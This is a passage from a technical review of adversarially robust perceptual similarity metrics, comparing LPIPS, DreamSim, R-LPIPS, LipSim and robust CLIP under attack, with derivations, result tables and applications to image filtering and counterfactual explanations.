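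The results for E-LPIPS and PIM are hard to interpret because their reversal rates vary little between attacks. Both metrics use random sampling, so some reversals may come from noise when two images have nearly equal scores. Scoring the unaltered images twice would show how many. On PieAPP, where the preferences were clearer, transferred PGD changes reversed the E-LPIPS ranking on 1.4% of triplets, compared with 11.4% for LPIPS with VGG. The PieAPP result supports the claim that averaging makes LPIPS more robust, but the BAPPS results do not clearly support it.

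### Agreement on images that nobody chose to fool the metric

These failures are compatible with the 0.94 correlation in the crowd study. If LPIPS were badly wrong for one in a million of the possible small changes to an image, a random sample of 2,800 pairs would probably contain none of them, and the correlation would not fall. PGD searches for such changes and needs only a few dozen gradient steps to find them.

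The crowd study gives little evidence about either kind of deliberate error. Its images were not a random sample, and two of the seven attacks, PPGD and LPA, searched within an LPIPS limit, but they searched for changes that fool a classifier rather than the most visible change the limit allowed. None of the seven attacks tried to raise LPIPS while keeping a change invisible. The study does support using LPIPS to compare the average visibility of attacks that ignore it, such as L2 and recolouring attacks.

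Laidlaw and colleagues' broader claim, that the LPIPS ball closely approximates the set of all imperceptible attacks, depends on LPIPS matching human perception. PAT's measured accuracy against L2, StAdv and the ImageNet-UA attacks would hold even if LPIPS were wrong, because those attacks are bounded in other ways.

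## Similarity metrics built to resist attack, from 2023

E-LPIPS made LPIPS harder to fool by averaging over random transformations. Later researchers changed the metric's training or network so that a single evaluation would be stable. R-LPIPS fits the weights of LPIPS on attacked images. LipSim uses a network whose output cannot change more than its input does, and robust CLIP metrics use adversarially trained image encoders.

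These methods are mainly meant to avoid assigning large distances to changes that nobody can see. A metric that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would meet this goal but be useless. A hardened metric's agreement with human judgments of similarity on unaltered images therefore matters as much as its score under attack.

### DreamSim and the NIGHTS judgments

LipSim and the robust CLIP metrics build on newer networks than LPIPS does. DreamSim, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, joins the embeddings from three vision transformers. An embedding is a single list of numbers that a network produces for a whole image. Two of the networks are versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and the third is DINO, which learns from images without labels. DreamSim's distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the joined embeddings, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

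Fu and colleagues fitted DreamSim to NIGHTS, a collection of human similarity judgments. *DiffSim* (2024) reports that NIGHTS has 20,019 triplets, each with a reference image, two variations and a label for the variation people judged closer. The images are synthetic and differ in things like pose, perspective, colour and the number of objects, whereas BAPPS has small patches with noise, blur and similar damage. NIGHTS therefore tests whether a metric matches people's sense of similarity between pictures, but gives little evidence about which changes they would miss.

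Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* that DreamSim agrees with people on 96.2% of the NIGHTS test triplets, up from 90.8% before fitting. Each triplet has one right answer, so a score can approach 100%, which is impossible under the usual BAPPS scoring.

DreamSim is very easy to attack. *LipSim* reports an attack on 500 ImageNet images that pushed each image's embedding as far as possible from its original value. This raised the mean DreamSim distance from 0 to about 0.6, which is roughly the distance DreamSim gives to photographs of quite different things. In a separate test on NIGHTS, altering only the reference image within an L2 bound of 0.5 lowered DreamSim's agreement with people from 96.2% to 46.3%. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, a change of 0.5 alters each pixel value by about a third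 of one brightness step.

### R-LPIPS

Ghazanfari and colleagues applied adversarial training to the 2AFC task on which Zhang and colleagues had fitted the LPIPS weights. Write $x$ for the reference, $x_0$ and $x_1$ for its two distorted versions, $h$ for the human judgment, and $g_\theta$ for the small network that predicts this judgment from the two distances, $D_0$ and $D_1$. R-LPIPS minimizes the prediction error $\ell$ after an attacker has changed one of the distorted versions:

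$$\min_{\theta,w}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\; \ell\left(g_\theta(D_0,D_1),\,h\right), \quad D_0 = d_w(x_0+\delta,\,x), \quad D_1 = d_w(x_1,\,x)$$

The table gives 2AFC scores on BAPPS, in percent, before and after a PGD attack that changes one distorted version by at most 8/255 in L-infinity norm. The R-LPIPS in the table was also trained against L-infinity attacks.

| Test set | LPIPS, before | LPIPS, after | R-LPIPS, before | R-LPIPS, after |
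|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 74.6 | 64.2 | 70.9 | 66.3 |
| CNN-based | 83.5 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 75.2 |
| Enlarging | 71.4 | 58.9 | 71.8 | 63.3 |
| Sharpening | 60.9 | 53.7 | 60.8 | 54.9 |
| Colorizing | 65.5 | 58.7 | 65.6 | 58.0 |
| In-between frames | 63.0 | 54.0 | 63.3 | 56.6 |
| Average | 69.8 | 59.9 | 69.2 | 62.4 |

R-LPIPS loses almost nothing on unaltered images, except on traditional distortions, but it gains only 2.5 points under attack. The attack also looks weak, because a strong attack on a ranking should push the score well below the 50% expected from guessing. Ghildyal and Liu had already reversed 78% of the rankings that LPIPS with AlexNet got right, using about half this limit. When Croce and colleagues later tested R-LPIPS with a stronger attack at 4/255, it agreed with people on only 16.2% of NIGHTS triplets.

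One likely reason is that training adjusts only the weights applied to AlexNet's channels, not AlexNet's own parameters, so it can reduce a fragile channel's influence but cannot make the channel less fragile.

The small distances that R-LPIPS gives to attacked images are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because the scale of a learned distance is arbitrary. Halving every weight in LPIPS would divide all its distances by four, so attacked images would seem closer even though the rankings were unchanged and the metric was no more robust.

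### The LipSim certificate

A function is 1-Lipschitz if the L2 distance between any two outputs is never greater than the L2 distance between their inputs. LipSim computes its embedding $f(x)$ with a network built entirely from 1-Lipschitz layers, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz.

The embedding also needs a length of 1, and dividing by the length would break the guarantee. Two embeddings of length 0.1, for example, would end up ten times as far apart. LipSim instead adds a constant to make the embedding longer than 1 and then moves it to the nearest point of the unit ball, which never increases distances. If an embedding is still shorter than 1 after the constant is added, LipSim gives no answer, but this never happened on NIGHTS.

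The distance is $d(x,x') = 1 - f(x)^\top f(x')$. Suppose that LipSim places $x_1$ closer to the reference $x$ than $x_0$. The margin of this decision is

$$M = d(x,x_0)-d(x,x_1) = f(x)^\top\left(f(x_1)-f(x_0)\right)$$

An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the reference changes the margin by

$$\left(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\right)^\top\left(f(x_1)-f(x_0)\right)$$

The size of an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, and the first length is at most $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ because $f$ is 1-Lipschitz. The new margin is therefore at least $M-\lVert\delta\rVert_2\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_0)\rVert_2$, so the decision cannot change while

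$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < R = \frac{M}{\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_0)\rVert_2}$$

For example, if the embeddings are (1, 0) for the reference, (0.8, 0.6) for $x_1$ and (0.6, −0.8) for $x_0$, the distances from the reference are 0.2 and 0.4, so $M = 0.2$. The embeddings of $x_1$ and $x_0$ are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, which gives a certified radius of 0.141. An older general result for Lipschitz classifiers would certify only $M/2$, or 0.1.

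Few networks with good embeddings are 1-Lipschitz, so LipSim is trained in two stages. It first learns to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet images, then trains on NIGHTS with a loss that penalizes margins below a set minimum. Raising that minimum gives more certificates but lowers agreement on unaltered images. The certified scores in the table are the percentage of triplets on which LipSim is right and provably stays right within an L2 radius.

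| Required margin | Unaltered images | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.4 | 83.3 | 65.4 | 43.7 | 21.1 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |

Agreement under attack was much higher than the certificates guarantee. The version with a margin of 0.2 had 82.9% agreement under attack at an L2 bound of 0.5, although only 11.2% of its decisions were certified at 0.42. At a bound of 3.0, it had 61.8% agreement, compared with 0.9% for DreamSim.

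Croce and colleagues tested published LipSim models on NIGHTS at the same L2 bound of 3.0, and the one with a margin of 0.2 scored 46.6%. Its clean score was also slightly different, at 88.5%, so the two tests probably did not use exactly the same model and settings. Even so, 46.6% is far above DreamSim's score.

The design that makes LipSim resistant to attack also makes it a weaker metric. It scores about ten points below DreamSim on unaltered NIGHTS images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, labelling each image from its ten nearest neighbours gave 85.3% accuracy with LipSim and 99.0% with DreamSim.

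### Adversarial training of CLIP without labels

Croce and colleagues started from the image encoder instead of the metric. They used an existing method, FARE, which trains a new encoder $\phi$ to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original encoder gave to the clean one:

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

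This training needs neither class labels nor human similarity judgments. It took two passes over ImageNet with an L-infinity perturbation bound of 4/255. The metric is the cosine similarity between embeddings, as in DreamSim. Croce and colleagues did the same with DINO.

The table gives each metric's percent agreement with people's choices. Attacks on the reference image are limited to 4/255 in L-infinity and 3 in L2. "Zero-shot" means the metric was never trained on human judgments.

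| Metric | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, L-infinity | NIGHTS, L2 | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP, zero-shot | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| Robust CLIP, fitted to NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |
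| DINO, zero-shot | 90.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 71.5 | 0.1 |
| Robust DINO, zero-shot | 90.9 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 23.7 |

(R-LPIPS and LipSim have identical BAPPS scores under L-infinity attack and also under L2 attack, so one pair may be a copying error.)

On NIGHTS, robust CLIP performs much better than the earlier hardened metrics, with and without an attack. The result seems solid because raising the number of attack steps from 100 to 1,000 left its L-infinity score at 74.3% and lowered its L2 score by half a point. An attack that uses no gradients also found no further failures.

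The BAPPS scores are far less reassuring. Zero-shot robust CLIP fell to 19.0% under the L-infinity attack and 6.0% under the L2 attack, both well below chance. Near-ties in BAPPS probably explain part of the fall, but a metric used to bound attacks has to tell such small distances apart.

### Does robustness improve agreement?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but Croce and colleagues claim that for similarity metrics it improves agreement with human judgments. The table compares results for one CLIP network before and after FARE. The THINGS task is to pick the odd one out of three images, and the landmark task is to find other photographs of the same Paris building. All figures are percentages, and the landmark scores are mean average precision.

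| Test | CLIP | Robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS, zero-shot | 87.2 | 90.6 |
| BAPPS, zero-shot | 68.2 | 74.0 |
| NIGHTS, after fitting to NIGHTS | 95.4 | 95.3 |
| BAPPS, after fitting to NIGHTS | 71.2 | 74.9 |
| THINGS, zero-shot | 50.7 | 51.2 |
| Finding landmarks | 74.6 | 64.1 |
| ImageNet classification | 71.8 | 62.6 |

The zero-shot gains were consistent, appearing in all four CLIP networks on both datasets and, more weakly, in DINO. The adversarial part of the training must be responsible for them, because without perturbations the original encoder would already have a FARE loss of zero, and training would not change it.

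However, the gain on NIGHTS almost disappears once both encoders train on NIGHTS, so ordinary CLIP seems to contain the same information and only has to be trained to weight it. The gain on BAPPS remains but shrinks from 5.8 points to 3.7. On THINGS the gain is half a point, and a related training method that uses ImageNet labels lowered the score to 48.1%.

Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that mean nothing to people and favours shape over texture. This is plausible, but Kumar and colleagues had found that ordinary networks with mediocre ImageNet accuracy often judge similarity better than accurate ones. Robust CLIP fits that pattern, since its ImageNet accuracy fell by nine points. The claim therefore seems right for judging which of two versions looks closer, but wrong as a general statement about embedding quality.

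### Certified classification under LPIPS

LipSim certifies rankings of images. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) certifies that a classifier's label stays the same everywhere within a given LPIPS distance of an image. Its classifiers store a set of labelled prototypes and give each image the label of the nearest one.

The geometry explains why this kind of classifier suits an LPIPS bound. The unweighted LPIPS distance is the L2 distance between the activation lists $\phi(x)$. Suppose that an image is at distance $a$ from a prototype of its own class and at a larger distance $b$ from a prototype of another class, and that the two prototypes are $c$ apart. The attacker has to reach the plane halfway between the prototypes, which is at a distance of

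$$\frac{b^2-a^2}{2c}$$

With $a = 0.6$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.8$, this is 0.4. The smallest such value over all prototypes of other classes is a certified LPIPS radius. The true safe radius may be larger, because the nearest point on the plane may not be the activation list of any real image.

LipSim's radius is also the distance from an embedding to a plane halfway between two points, and it needs a 1-Lipschitz network to convert that distance into one in pixels. A certificate under an LPIPS bound doesn't need such a network, because the bound is already a distance between activations.

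*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports Voráček and Hein's CIFAR-10 results as 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy under LPIPS. It compares them with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that has 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% accuracy under attack. The ResNet-50 figures are those for AlexNet-bounded PAT under LPA, so the LPIPS bound is presumably the same 0.5.

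If so, the prototype classifier is clearly more robust than PAT inside this ball. Its 40.5% is a lower bound on robust accuracy and PAT's 9.8% is an upper bound, so a weak attack cannot explain the difference. The certificate also shows that a classifier can be fairly accurate throughout much of the LPIPS ball, which no PAT network had achieved.

But the result depends on measuring changes with LPIPS. A faint pattern that greatly changes an image's activations is outside the certified ball, and Ghazanfari and colleagues had found such patterns for almost every image they tried. The ball also excludes many ordinary attacks, since the images from Laidlaw and colleagues' other CIFAR-10 attacks had an average LPIPS distance of 1.13. The certificate therefore does not protect against other kinds of attack, as PAT was meant to do.

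### Why a hardened metric is not yet a training bound

An obvious next step is to replace LPIPS in perceptual adversarial training (PAT) with a metric built to resist attack. Ghazanfari and colleagues used R-LPIPS only to attack PAT networks that were already trained. They suggested also training networks with it, which they called R-PAT, but left this to future work.

LipSim's guarantee might seem to make it the better candidate, but the guarantee covers too little. Because its embeddings have length 1, the distance between an image and its altered copy is half the squared L2 distance between their embeddings, so

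$$d(x,x+\delta) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

A change with an L2 length of 0.42 therefore has a LipSim distance of at most 0.09. A training ball with a LipSim threshold of 0.09 would contain all such changes, but so would an ordinary L2 ball with a radius of 0.42, which is much easier to search. This radius is only about an eleventh of the 4.7 that Laidlaw and colleagues used on ImageNet-100.

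The guarantee rules nothing out for changes with an L2 length of 2 or more, because it then allows a distance of at least 2, the largest that LipSim can give to any pair of images. People in the crowd study rarely noticed attacks with an L2 bound of 2.4. A LipSim ball guaranteed to include every change of that size would have to include every possible image. A researcher could instead choose a smaller threshold from measured distances, but the certificate would then no longer justify trusting the ball.

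A training bound must also exclude images with a different label, and a 1-Lipschitz network does not ensure this. It limits the distance that a small change can produce, but a picture of another object can still be very close to the original by this metric.

Croce and colleagues compared ordinary and robust CLIP by starting from a grey image and changing its pixels until its embedding matched that of a photograph. The cosine similarity to the photograph reached 0.99 with ordinary CLIP and 1.00 with robust CLIP. The ordinary CLIP image still looked like noise, while the robust CLIP image showed recognizably the same thing as the photograph, including small details such as text. As an independent check, they measured similarity to the originals with robust DINO, which averaged 0.53 for the robust CLIP images and 0.09 for the ordinary CLIP images.

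Some of the matching pictures were mirrored or slightly shifted versions of the photograph. A ball that contains them could suit a defender who wants to preserve labels, since mirroring a dog does not change its label, but it would not be useful for describing invisible changes. NIGHTS also does not help to set a threshold for visibility. It has a just-noticeable-difference (JND) part, but according to *LipSim* that part had not yet been released in 2023.

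### Filtering images

Hardened metrics are more directly useful where an attacker wants to fool the metric itself. For example, Croce and colleagues built a filter for pornographic images that compares each new image with a stored collection of labelled images and gives it the label of its nearest neighbour. Their attacker knew the metric but not the collection, and tried to make unsafe images pass as safe within an L-infinity bound of 8/255.

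| Metric | Unsafe images caught, clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| DreamSim | 95.6% | 5.4% |
| R-LPIPS | 62.6% | 35.2% |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 65.8% | 26.2% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.2% | 75.0% |

They also attacked the detector used to filter LAION-5B, a very large collection of images and captions. It caught 99.6% of unsafe images before the attack and 28.2% afterwards. Rejecting any image flagged by either this detector or robust CLIP raised the detection rate under attack to 91.0%. But an attacker can easily make this combination reject safe images, since it accepted only 9.3% of them after they were attacked.

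### Counterfactual explanations

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use robust features to explain a classifier's decisions. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed image that gets a different label, such as a picture of a cat altered just enough to be classified as a dog. Finding one is almost the same problem as finding an adversarial example, except that the change must be visible and meaningful.

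Their method searches the images that a generator $g$ can produce from short codes $z$. It represents a gradual change as a path of codes $z_0,\ldots,z_T$ and measures each step with several layers $h_k$ of an adversarially trained ResNet-50:

$$E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k \frac{1}{N_k}\left\lVert h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of activations in layer $k$. Because the steps are squared, the energy $E$ is lowest for a short path with even steps. When a single feature moves from 0 to 1 in two steps, the squares sum to 0.5 if it passes through 0.5, but to 0.82 if it passes through 0.9.

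The search has two phases:

1. Join the cat to a real photograph of a dog, keep both ends fixed, and adjust the images between them to lower $E$.
2. Release the dog's end and minimize $E$ plus a penalty for losing the label "dog". At intervals, cut the path back to the dog image on it that is closest to the original cat.

Zaher and colleagues compared paths between the same images under different distances. In their examples, pixel distance produced incoherent blends, an ordinary ResNet-50 produced fading and sudden changes, and the robust network produced smooth transitions.

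The next table compares the final images for animal photographs with those from two earlier methods. REVISE penalizes pixel distance, and RSGD-C follows the features of an ordinary classifier. The robust feature distance is computed with a different robust network from the one used in the search.

| Method | Label changed | L2 | LPIPS | R-LPIPS | Robust feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
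| REVISE | 98% | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 2.70 |
| RSGD-C | 94% | 1.45 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 1.75 |
| Robust paths | 95% | 1.14 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

REVISE's images are the closest to the originals in L2 distance but the furthest under the three feature-based distances. They often contained artifacts, or changed the label without meaningfully changing the picture. The robust paths' very large lead in the last column is partly expected, because the method minimizes a similar distance, but that does not explain their lead under LPIPS.

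The robust distance alone is probably not enough to avoid adversarial examples. A nearly invisible change that fools the classifier should also have a small robust distance, so a search that started at the cat image could stop at such a change. Starting from a real dog image and moving towards the cat makes this less likely.
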